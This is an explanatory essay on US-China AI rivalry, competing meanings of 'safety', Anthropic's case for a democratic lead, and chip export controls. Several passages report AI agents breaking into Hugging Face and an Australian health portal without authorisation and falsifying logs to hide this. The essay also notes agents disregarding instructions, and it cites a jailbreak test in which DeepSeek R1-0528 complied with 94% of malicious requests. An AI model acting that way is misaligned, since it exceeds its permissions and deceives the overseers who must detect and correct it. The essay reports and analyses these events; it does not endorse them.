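# Western strategy on AI safety and competition with China, and the regulation of private technology firms

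## The rivalry in AI and the terms needed to follow it

The United States and China are the two leading powers in artificial intelligence (AI), and each treats the technology as a source of wealth and military strength. Officials in Washington, London and Brussels want to stay ahead of China, but they also want to prevent the systems their companies are building from causing a disaster. These goals can conflict. If a company delays a new system for three months of testing, its competitors have three more months to catch up, and a government that requires the testing may worry that China will benefit.

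Governments sometimes cooperate and compete on AI at the same time. At a summit in late September 2026, President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for warning each other of AI incidents. But Trump had made clear that he did not want to share the American technological lead, according to VOA, the US government's international broadcaster. A lead here usually means the number of months between when one country's best systems appear and when the other country matches them. Trump's administration calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the same talks may be described as being about AI or SI.

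### Who is competing

Private companies build the leading American AI systems. The names that recur are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with Nvidia, which designs the chips. The US government buys from these firms, runs tests through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and decides what they may sell abroad. It does the last through export controls, which require a company to obtain a government licence before selling or transferring a technology to another country.

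Allies and partners matter partly because they own pieces of the supply chain that America lacks. The Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures the chips that American companies design. Britain and the European Union matter more for the rules they make.

China is what scholars call a party-state, in which the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) governs and the ministries carry out its policies. But its leading AI developers are companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and the internet group Alibaba. Huawei is the main domestic supplier of chips. The national AI plan of 2017, translated in *Full Translation* (Creemers, Webster and colleagues, 2017), lists "market-dominant" among its principles and leaves the choice of technical direction largely to firms. The US Department of Defense and the People's Liberation Army (PLA),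 China's armed forces, both want what their countries' AI companies make.

American technology firms have much larger budgets than their Chinese rivals. In *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, his testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Chan (2026) compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025 alone. He put the combined 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft at $650 billion.

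Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, also doubts that everyone is running the same race. He says Chinese policymakers are not pursuing "artificial general intelligence", a system that would match people at nearly all mental work. They want AI in factories, hospitals, schools and government offices, and they care about cheap models and robots. The word "race" still fits part of the competition. Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about general intelligence, and the 2017 plan aimed not only to put AI to use but also to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

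### Models, chips and copies

A model is a program that has learned patterns from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It stores what it has learned in its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that training repeatedly adjusts. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

The UK government's *Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) defines frontier models as those that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, so the frontier moves as models improve. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which a Beijing group wrote with a co-lead at Cambridge, gives a similar definition. It is based on capability, with no fixed threshold of size or computing power, and includes robots and agents. An agent is a system that plans and carries out multi-step tasks, using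 software tools, with little human intervention. The two sides mostly agree, at least on the basic vocabulary.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train and run models, and most of it comes from specialised chips in large data centres. Engineers measure the compute used in a training run in FLOP (individual arithmetic operations). *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by over 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. Compute is the easiest ingredient of AI for a government to control, because chips have to be physically shipped across borders, whereas ideas and data can be sent as text. This control is incomplete, since a developer can rent chips in a foreign data centre over a network (remote access) without importing any. Chan counts overseas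 compute and smuggling among the likely reasons that Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind.

Most top American models are closed, meaning that customers send requests to the company's servers and never receive the model itself. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. DeepSeek published its R1 model in January 2025, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes instructions for getting from the download to a working model in a handful of commands, given sixteen Nvidia chips. Such openness helps researchers, small firms and poorer countries, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a model after its release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can use it without being monitored. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that misuse of open-weight models is a problem countries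 share, whichever of them released the weights.

Distillation is a common technique for training a "student" model to imitate a more capable "teacher" model's answers to a large number of questions. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models, four built on Alibaba's Qwen and two on Meta's Llama. According to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), these students performed better than they would have if DeepSeek had trained them the way it trained R1, and two of them beat OpenAI's o1-mini on coding and mathematical reasoning.

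The dispute between the countries concerns distillation without permission from the teacher model's developer. Anthropic has accused several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of collecting its models' answers on a large scale, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns that use networks of accounts to hide who is asking. Chan takes the accusations seriously but thinks distillation explains only part of Chinese progress, because it improves a model only up to a point and American researchers recognise real inventions in the Chinese papers.

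The rivalry concerns generals as well as trade ministries because a general-purpose model can serve both civilian and military users. A model that can write software can also write malicious software, and one that can summarise reports and compare plans for a shipping company can do the same for a military headquarters. The 2017 plan names command and decision-making, "military deduction" (roughly, war-gaming) and defence equipment as uses for AI, and calls for technology to move both ways between civilian and military users, a policy usually known as military-civil fusion. American officials also saw military uses for AI. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced limits on chip sales, and the reasons given included faster and more accurate Chinese military planning and logistics,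 and better autonomous weapons systems. Even with a good model, an army still has to fit it into its own networks, procedures and training, which is slow work anywhere.

### From the 2017 plan to the break-ins of 2026

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, released its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 20 July 2017. Under the plan, China was to keep pace with the most advanced countries by 2020, lead in some technologies by 2025, and lead overall by 2030, with a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan. The plan acknowledged that China lacked high-end chips, among other things. It also called for AI that would be "safe, reliable, and controllable", and for laws and security assessments by 2025. Beijing therefore wanted both speed and safety from the start, and faced its own version of the West's problem of pursuing them together.

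The American answer came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created under its 2019 defence act and which issued its final report in March 2021 (Defense One, *US Unprepared for AI Competition with China, Commission Finds*, 2021). Its chair was Eric Schmidt, formerly of Google, and its vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, they told Congress that America "must win" the AI competition with China, which they also called a competition of values, pointing to Chinese surveillance and repression. They also worried that a single plant, separated from China by 110 miles of water, made the vast majority of the most advanced chips. The commission wanted the United States to stay "two generations ahead" in chipmaking, VentureBeat reported. But South China Morning Post's *US must face artificial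 intelligence competition from China* quotes its view that America could compete without ending joint research or cutting off all trade in technology.

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted China's ability to buy advanced AI chips and to make its own. Earlier restrictions had mostly named particular companies. In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) regard the October rules as the decisive shift because they targeted the compute on which all frontier models depend.

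Thirteen months later, at the first AI Safety Summit, held by Britain at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, the United States and China were among 28 countries that joined the European Union in endorsing a declaration on AI risk. It said that many of these risks are international and "best addressed through international cooperation", but it bound no one to anything specific. The declaration is notable for its timing, because Washington was by then restricting China's access to chips while also discussing catastrophic risk with Chinese officials, and it has continued to do some of both.

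DeepSeek's R1 followed in January 2025. In the company's own tests, it matched o1, then one of OpenAI's strongest models, on many reasoning and mathematics problems, and DeepSeek gave the weights away. Jin and colleagues note that the firm had relied on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for the Chinese market to comply with the earlier American limits. People disagree about what this shows, and the release alone is not enough to settle the question. Some conclude that the controls failed, since a Chinese company nearly caught up anyway. Others argue that DeepSeek used chips the rules still allowed, so its success is little evidence of what a tighter rule would have done.

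Much of the argument about runaway AI rested on laboratory tests and theory until 2026, when AI agents began breaking into real systems without anyone's authorisation. In July, during what was meant to be a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models got into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and tried to hide the intrusion by falsifying logs. VOA, which relayed Reuters' account of this, added that Australia later reported a breach of a government health data portal by an OpenAI agent.

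### Three things people mean by "safety"

The first is accident, in which no one intends the harm. The extreme case is loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as AI systems operating outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. In February 2026 they judged, using evidence from before December 2025, that current systems lacked the capabilities for it. The intrusion at Hugging Face falls short of that definition because people found it and could respond. But agents that take unauthorised actions and then hide the evidence are the same kind of failure on a smaller scale, and the February judgement probably needs to be reconsidered.

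The second is misuse, in which a person uses an AI system to do harm, though the system itself may work perfectly. Bengio and colleagues cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software, an ability useful to both attackers and defenders. They also report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Misuse is difficult for any country to deal with alone. Chan describes how a careful criminal could split a project between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough to become suspicious.

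The third is escalation between armed forces. In VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says the PLA wants AI so that it can decide faster than its enemy. Liao fears that commanders under wartime pressure will come to rely on AI recommendations. Escalation is possible even if each side's system does roughly what its owners wanted, because there may be less time to find out that the other side's move was a mistake.

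This third meaning is largely missing from the best-known safety documents. The Bletchley Declaration has no passage on armed forces, Bengio and colleagues give them no chapter, and the World Internet Conference group calls military AI important but excludes it from their study. Yet the categories overlap, because an accident of the first kind could become a crisis of the third. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks how either government would convince the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack if runaway agents got into sensitive Chinese or American infrastructure.

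Officials do not always make clear which meaning they intend. After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement from the talks contains this. China's state news agency reported that Xi had proposed that the two countries keep AI "under human control", as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That phrase could refer to human control of weapons such as missile batteries, but it could equally refer to preventing AI agents from escaping human control, so the two accounts may not describe the same promise.

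### Slow down or hurry?

Does a government that wants safe AI have reason to slow down, to hurry, or to do each in different places?

Politicians have given the simple answers. Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, wants Congress to urgently pause advanced AI development. Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, but says "we have to be careful". Schmidt and Work wanted to win the competition with China and to race alongside partners on projects such as vaccines. Chan wants America to compete hard while working out common safety protocols with China wherever their interests overlap.

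The three meanings of safety support different conclusions about how fast to develop and adopt AI, so a single answer for "AI" as a whole looks doubtful. Fear of losing control is a reason to train and release frontier models more slowly, but a weaker one if a less careful developer elsewhere gets there first. An American delay gives people time to prepare defences against misuse, but less time if a comparable model is about to appear with open weights. To limit the risk of escalation, a military might adopt AI quickly for supply and maintenance but refuse to let it shorten the decision to fire, so the same ministry would be speeding up some uses and slowing down others.

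Much also depends on how each government sees the US lead in AI. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and that this complicates any talks on cooperation. Chan, whom The Straits Times quoted before the Shenzhen meeting, thought Trump's confidence in the lead gave him more room to approve such talks. Both could be right, because China and Trump may view the same gap differently.

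## The argument that democracies must keep a lead

Politicians and company heads often say that America must stay ahead of China in AI, and they tend to leave out part of the reasoning. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. Frontier AI will shift military and political power towards the countries that have it.
2. An authoritarian state would use it to repress its own people and coerce others.
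3. The democracies are ahead now and can stay ahead.
4. A lead gives them room to be careful with dangerous systems, and a stronger position in talks.

The point about caution makes this an argument about safety as well as power. A person who accepted everything except that point could conclude that America should simply go as fast as it can.

The fullest recent statement of this argument is Anthropic's policy paper *2028*, published on 14 May 2026. Its evidence about power comes mainly from Mythos Preview, a model the company released to selected partners in April. The model can find weaknesses in software and chain them into an attack without help. With access to it, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the CCP would have had first access to it and could have used it against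 American infrastructure.

The company argues that rulers have always needed large numbers of people to carry out surveillance and arrests, which has limited repression, and that capable AI could take over much of that work. The CCP's large-scale use of facial recognition and biometric data in Xinjiang is documented, but the use of frontier models for the same purpose is still a forecast. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, says that China exports its surveillance technology, but also that American technology companies abroad "often accommodate, if not actively support" the same practices. A system's country of origin may therefore be a weaker guide to its use than the argument assumes.

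### What people want the lead for

According to *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, Transformer's critical history of the idea, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence made an early version of this argument in 2021 and also wanted the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI.

Two essays published in 2024 made the argument more urgent by predicting that AI would match human experts within a few years. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the free world's survival depended on building such AI before the CCP did, and he called for a trillion-dollar expansion of computing and electricity supply. He also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could give up part of it to get safety right, while a lead of a few weeks would be too short for this.

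The other essay was *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who proposed an "entente" of allied democracies. As Transformer summarises the plan, the allies would build AI quickly and keep the key chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then either become liberal democracies and share the economic benefits, or face a bloc with a superior AI-equipped military. Amodei now wants to use the lead mostly to gain time to make AI safe, whereas in 2024 he wanted to use it to secure a political settlement.

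The Trump administration has kept the goal of winning the AI race but has been less consistent about what winning means. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 seeks "global dominance". Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence a harmful distraction. For David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, winning meant that "the world runs on the American technology stack". That is a lead in adoption, which a country could hold without always having the best model. But in September 2026 Trump said that "whoever wins AI wins", and Treasury Secretary Bessent said of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". Both remarks, quoted in The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, sound much closer to Aschenbrenner's view than to Sacks's.

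People who agree that America should lead may want lasting dominance, a limited lead that gives them time to work on safety, or a world that uses American products. They also disagree about whether Nvidia should sell chips to China. Sacks argued that it is better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than for China to learn to make its own. Anthropic thinks America's lead depends on those chips, and that selling them to China would give it up.

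### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

Anthropic describes two possible worlds in 2028, by which time it expects AI to be like a "country of geniuses in a data center". In the good one, Washington has tightened chip controls, cracked down on smuggling and on the rental of restricted chips abroad, and made distillation harder. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's, and the gap is growing. When an American laboratory makes a major advance in 2028, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules and repair their software. Chinese AI firms sell to a narrow group of autocracies. The American advantage deters aggression and gives Washington leverage over Beijing on AI governance and trade.

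In the bad scenario, the US government has left the loopholes open or loosened the controls. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China more than makes up for the gap by deploying them faster in its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries, offering cheap second-tier models that are good enough. The PLA's hackers have got further into critical infrastructure in most of the world.

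The bad world looks a lot like the present as far as models go. Anthropic put the American lead in May at "at least several months", with some uncertainty. Its proposals would have to make that lead much longer, because preserving today's gap would be close to failure.

The figure of 12 to 24 months also has limited support. Anthropic says such a lead "may be possible" if Washington cuts off access to both chips and distillation, and it cites a study in which tighter controls leave America with about 11 times the compute of China's AI sector. But it does not explain how an advantage in compute translates into months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* offers a rough check. It estimates that Chinese laboratories are 6 to 7 months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work so closely. That is barely within Anthropic's range,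 and export rules cannot stop all of this following, because some of it relies on blog posts and ideas that spread from San Francisco house parties. Tighter chip controls might add more months, but 24 still looks optimistic.

The company divides the competition into four fronts:

- intelligence, or who develops the most capable models
- domestic adoption, or who puts AI to best use in business and government
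- global distribution, or whose chips and models the rest of the world runs on
- resilience, or who stays politically stable through the economic upheaval

It ranks intelligence first because better models also help with adoption and exports. But it concedes that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster and selling it more cheaply. It gives resilience only a few lines, although a government facing mass unemployment might struggle to keep any technological lead.

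Some of the military reasoning is hasty. Anthropic says a regime could field a new capability in "weeks, not years", whether for finding software flaws or coordinating a swarm of drones. This is believable for software flaws, since an attacker needs little besides the model and a target, but less so for a swarm, which also needs aircraft, radios and trained units.

The paper claims that a close race would push companies to release models before testing them properly and make governments afraid to regulate. It adds that safety talks with China are most likely to succeed when America is far ahead. Anthropic also cites weak safety testing among Chinese developers as a reason to want them behind.

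Neither scenario includes an American laboratory losing control of its own system, an American government misusing one, or China taking drastic action to stop America from pulling further ahead. Considering only two scenarios makes it easy to assume that if the first comes about, the remaining problems will resolve themselves. Amodei himself addressed the danger of losing control of AI systems four months later.

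Anthropic also stands to gain from what it recommends. Chip controls hold back its competitors, action against distillation protects its main product, and promoting American AI abroad would bring it customers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company is preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. These interests don't make the argument wrong, but they do mean that the paper's figures and forecasts need support from people with less to gain. The figure of 12 to 24 months has little such support.

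### Slowing down by the length of the lead

Amodei (2026) argued in September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which he says has made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He thinks that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with the same disregard for its instructions could take over much of the internet.

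He did not favour a slowdown in 2023. The models of that period were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little about dangerous models by studying them. They can learn a great deal about what goes wrong from today's models, and he believes that "even an extra year or two" of work on them could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. Anthropic has committed to this without waiting for other companies. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, which would require government help with competition law. Third, the democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. According to The New Indian Express, Amodei sets out four levels of agreement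 with China, from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The third level is a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself, modelled on the Cold War's arms limitation talks. The newspaper objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions.

Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead over China, according to *The Race to What?*, a critical reply to his essay (Bauschard, 2026). If they slowed further, Chinese projects would move ahead. Amodei says this would pose "grave danger" because those projects would either run the risks that American companies had avoided, or avoid them too and dominate the democracies militarily.

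This means the lead can be used up. Suppose it is seven months, and new rules make a year's worth of American progress take fifteen months. If China keeps its pace, the lead shrinks by three months each time, and after two rounds one month is left. Amodei wants a year or two, but the lead available is perhaps half a year, which helps explain why he also wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on distillation. The New Indian Express describes slowing down and widening the lead as a tension that his essay leaves unresolved. The two are consistent if the controls slow China by at least as much as the rules slow America, but then the plan depends on the controls working.

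The lead might last longer than this suggests. ChinaTalk argues that if Chinese laboratories gain about six months by learning from new American models, and American companies hold those models back for an extra six, the Chinese laboratories have to wait as well, so the gap may barely change. Limiting the compute or methods that American companies use for training would shrink the lead more, though probably not eliminate it. But delaying releases does less to address the danger that persuaded Amodei. The attack on Hugging Face happened during a test inside a company, and a company that delays a release can still build and run more capable agents internally.

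Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the more ordinary safety rules under discussion would reduce the American advantage by only about 1 or 2 per cent. If that is roughly right, most safety policy barely affects the lead, and the dispute is really about deliberate slowdowns such as Amodei's.

### A race without a finish line

Critics of the race often start by asking where it ends. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) say in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the contest with China isn't a race and isn't worth pursuing. The writer Dan Wang, quoted by the Lowy Institute, accepts that AI is important but doubts that the first country to build a superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage. He wants America to build more power stations and revive its factories.

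The Cold War gives some support to this view. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, a clearer lead than anyone claims in AI, but it could not stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe or building a bomb. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, raises a related problem in *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl 2025). Policymakers in Washington agree that the United States must compete with China but have never agreed on how the competition should end. Some of Kahl's colleagues hope to contain the CCP until it collapses, as earlier officials hoped to do with the Soviet Union. Kahl thinks this is infeasible and could cause a catastrophic war.

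This objection weakens the premise about power only in its extreme form, the hope of lasting dominance. Anthropic agrees that there is no finish line, and a temporary advantage in cyberattack or drones could still do a lot of damage. A better reply is that AI may differ from the bomb because it speeds up its own development. Anthropic argues that more compute allows more experiments, which produce better methods and then better models, so a small lead grows. If so, the follower could reach a point where it can no longer catch up, even if there is no finish line.

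The main factual disagreement is probably over whether leads grow or shrink with time. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman argue in an article that Kritik Bakis reposted as *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that people who put frontier research first are assuming that breakthroughs compound and are hard to copy. The record up to late 2025 suggests that leads shrink. In November 2025, Kahl said that a gap he would once have put at one or two years had narrowed to about six months. Amodei's report that AI now helps to build AI is evidence that leads grow, but it is recent and comes from one of the companies involved. According to a summary by Observatorio Global UDLAP, Sullivan and Feldman advise governments to plan for several possible futures, which seems sensible given the mixed evidence.

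### Two AI powers

Kahl also doubts that either country will lead in everything. The introduction to his Foreign Affairs article, *The Myth of the AI Race*, criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with a single winner. In a longer extract reposted on QOSHE, he forecasts an "asymmetric" AI bipolarity. American firms would keep the best models and the most valuable services, while Chinese firms would spread cheaper technology around the world and put AI into machines and factories. He considers the difference between the two countries' best models already marginal for everyday work such as translation or routine coding.

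*Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, an essay by Kahl and Jim Mitre, describes five races. Four are over innovation, use by national security agencies, use in the economy, and influence on other countries' technology. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl told Chivvis both sides should avoid. He also said China is the country most likely to "completely eat our lunch" in turning software into robots and other physical products.

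If Bauschard is right, democracies can hold a lead in some things but not in others. He asks what the lead is supposed to be in, since the United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problem while China has AI in more cars and hospitals. He argues that a lead matters only when it changes what one country can do to the other, as it would if American defenders could not detect or recover from Chinese cyberattacks.

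Anthropic can accept much of Kahl's description, because it already lists adoption and distribution as separate fronts. It can also reply that bipolarity is partly Washington's choice. Kahl thought his forecast more likely after Trump decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers, and Washington could reverse that decision. But an export ban would do little about China's strength in manufacturing, so the United States might still face a second AI power even if it followed Anthropic's advice.

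### Does the best model win?

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes the most developed historical case against focusing on frontier models. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argued that countries rose through past industrial revolutions more by spreading general-purpose technologies across the economy than by inventing them first. Germany led the world in chemicals before the First World War, for example, but America overtook its rivals because it trained many ordinary engineers and used machine tools in a wide range of industries. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* applies the same idea to the present. It measures success by how widely industries adopt AI, and says that leads on benchmarks change hands monthly and bring no durable advantage.

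This challenges the link between having the best models and national power. It gives Beijing only limited reassurance, because Ding has also argued that China is weaker at spreading new technologies than at inventing them. That judgement predates China's current drive to put AI into every industry, and Kahl's remarks about robots suggest that it may be becoming outdated.

Ding's history seems a better guide to economic strength than to cyberattacks. Electricity took decades to change factories because owners had to rebuild them. A model that finds flaws in other people's software is useful immediately, and defenders may need months to fix them all. So a short lead in models might matter a great deal to a spy agency but hardly at all to economic growth. Someone who wants the lead for the sake of growth has more reason to worry about schools and power stations than about being six months ahead.

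### Power at home

The premise about repression concerns authoritarian states and doesn't address what a democracy, or a company inside one, would do with the same systems. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* calls the leading laboratories "powerful geopolitical actors in their own right" because they hold most of the knowledge of how to build frontier models. Bauschard asks why anyone should assume that the US government would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh every other source of strength. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but he objects to letting the industry police itself, especially the company that is currently winning.

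The people he has in mind concede much of this. Sam Altman of OpenAI has named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of two major risks from AI, according to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026). In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote about the abuse of AI inside democracies (SiliconANGLE, 2026) and listed AI companies themselves as a danger, a tier below authoritarian states (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026).

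Defenders of a democratic lead can reply that an American president still faces courts, elections and a free press, while Xi does not. That is a good reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but it does not make an American lead safe. The bigger and longer the lead, the more depends on those institutions continuing to work. The evaluators whom Amodei wants inside companies could help by reporting unsafe practices, but they would have no say over how a government used a model it had bought.

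### Who profits from the story

Transformer traces how technology companies have used China to get what they want in Washington. In 2017, Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta warned senators in 2018 that limits on facial recognition would leave America behind. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that SB 1047, a bill requiring safety tests for powerful models, would let China take the lead. After publishing his essay, Aschenbrenner started a fund that invests largely in chips, energy and data centres and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion.

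This does not refute any of the four premises, because a person can profit from a true belief. But it does give us reason to discount what the companies say about China and check it against other evidence. The evidence Transformer reports supports Chan's doubt that both countries are running the same race. Beijing's main plan for spreading AI through the economy, AI+, never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the government has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a serious state project to build AGI would require. However, this evidence does little to weaken the claim that China could use a powerful model once one of its companies had built it, whatever the government originally planned.

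There are also commercial interests on both sides. Nvidia, which calls export controls "misguided", makes money by selling chips, while Anthropic gains when its rivals have fewer chips. Transformer discloses that its main funder has close links with Anthropic, which makes its criticism of Amodei a little more persuasive. Rejecting every argument from an interested party would leave very few on either side.

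### Whether a lead buys caution

The remaining objections concern the fourth premise, on which the safety case depends. CNAS (2019) argued that the real danger to each country was the belief that it was in a race, because this would lead everyone to deploy unsafe systems. Anthropic's reply is that the pressure to do so is worst when the competitors are level, so a long lead should relieve it. Researchers have built formal models of this question, and not all of the results support Anthropic's view.

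A national lead also differs from a company's lead. In June, the historian Niall Ferguson described two barely controlled races, one between the superpowers and the other among a handful of companies (Ferguson 2026). If America were two years ahead of China, OpenAI could still be only two weeks ahead of Anthropic, and both would have the same reasons to hurry. Amodei's second step is meant to deal with this but needs a government willing to let competitors agree on a speed. Trump rejected a slowdown within days of the essay, even though the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had supported it.

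In bargaining, the stronger side can offer and threaten more, but the weaker side has to believe that a deal would leave it better off. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, describing Amodei's plan as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". A state newspaper could be expected to object, but the plan does combine an invitation to cooperate with tighter limits on China's chips, and a Chinese official could reasonably wonder what China would gain. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, heard a milder version of the complaint at a 2025 meeting in Shanghai, where a Chinese participant said that America's declared pursuit of dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety measures.

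Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that if Beijing believed American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, it might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became permanent. A lead of 12 to 24 months that kept growing, as in Anthropic's good scenario, is the kind most likely to cause that fear. A smaller, steadier lead would alarm Beijing less, but it would also provide less of the time that Amodei wants.

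## How large the American lead is and how chip controls are meant to keep it

Estimates from 2026 mostly put the best American models four to seven months ahead of the best Chinese ones, well short of the 12 to 24 months Anthropic wants. The estimates are based on different kinds of measurement, so they aren't all estimates of the same lead.

To express a lead in months, researchers choose a set of tests and count the time between the first American model to reach a certain score and the first Chinese model to match it. The result depends on which tests they use and on whether they date each model by its release or by the day its developer finished training it.

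Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, put the lag of open-weight models at 4 months in 2026. Chinese companies publish many of the popular open-weight models, but the figure is not a direct measure of China's lag. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have begun to withhold their best models. If those are better than the published ones, China is closer than Epoch's figure suggests. American companies also withhold models, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, and that widens the true gap.

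The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, found a gap of 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. This measure is more relevant to security officials, since even a short lead in finding software flaws can be useful. But it covers only one skill, and a controlled test can't fully reproduce a live network whose owners notice an attack and respond.

In a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation that Anthropic cites, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique. American reference models complied with 8%. R1-0528 dates from May 2025, and the test measured safeguards rather than ability. DeepSeek could narrow this gap without more chips, although anyone who downloaded the weights could then remove the new safeguards.

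A lag in months also doesn't show how fast the leader is improving, so it could stay the same for years while the difference in ability grew. If American models now improve twice as fast as they did two years ago, a six-month lag today is as large a difference in ability as a one-year lag was then.

### The gap in compute

The difference in computing power is much larger. According to an analysis of company product plans cited by Anthropic, Huawei will produce 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The unit is total processing performance (TPP), which American export rules also use. A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 16,000.

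The 4% figure leaves out other chipmakers in both countries. Google and Amazon make their own AI chips, which adds to the American total, but Nvidia also sells to customers worldwide, so not all of its output is American compute. Chan (2026) reports that Huawei accounted for about half of the domestic AI chips sold in China in 2025, so counting the other Chinese makers might very roughly double the 4%. Cambricon, one of those makers, planned to deliver 500,000 chips in 2026, compared with 750,000 of Huawei's latest model.

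TPP also doesn't measure how well chips work together. Huawei compensates for weaker chips by wiring hundreds of them into one system, which uses more electricity than an American system with the same computing power. China has plenty of cheap electricity, so the extra consumption may be worthwhile.

More seriously, the figure counts only new production, so it omits the Nvidia chips already in China, those smuggled in, and those that Chinese companies rent abroad. These chips help explain how laboratories with so little domestic hardware have stayed within months of the frontier.

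Chinese chips made up 41% of the Chinese market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. American rules had removed much of the competition, so this gain is weaker evidence of Chinese production than it looks.

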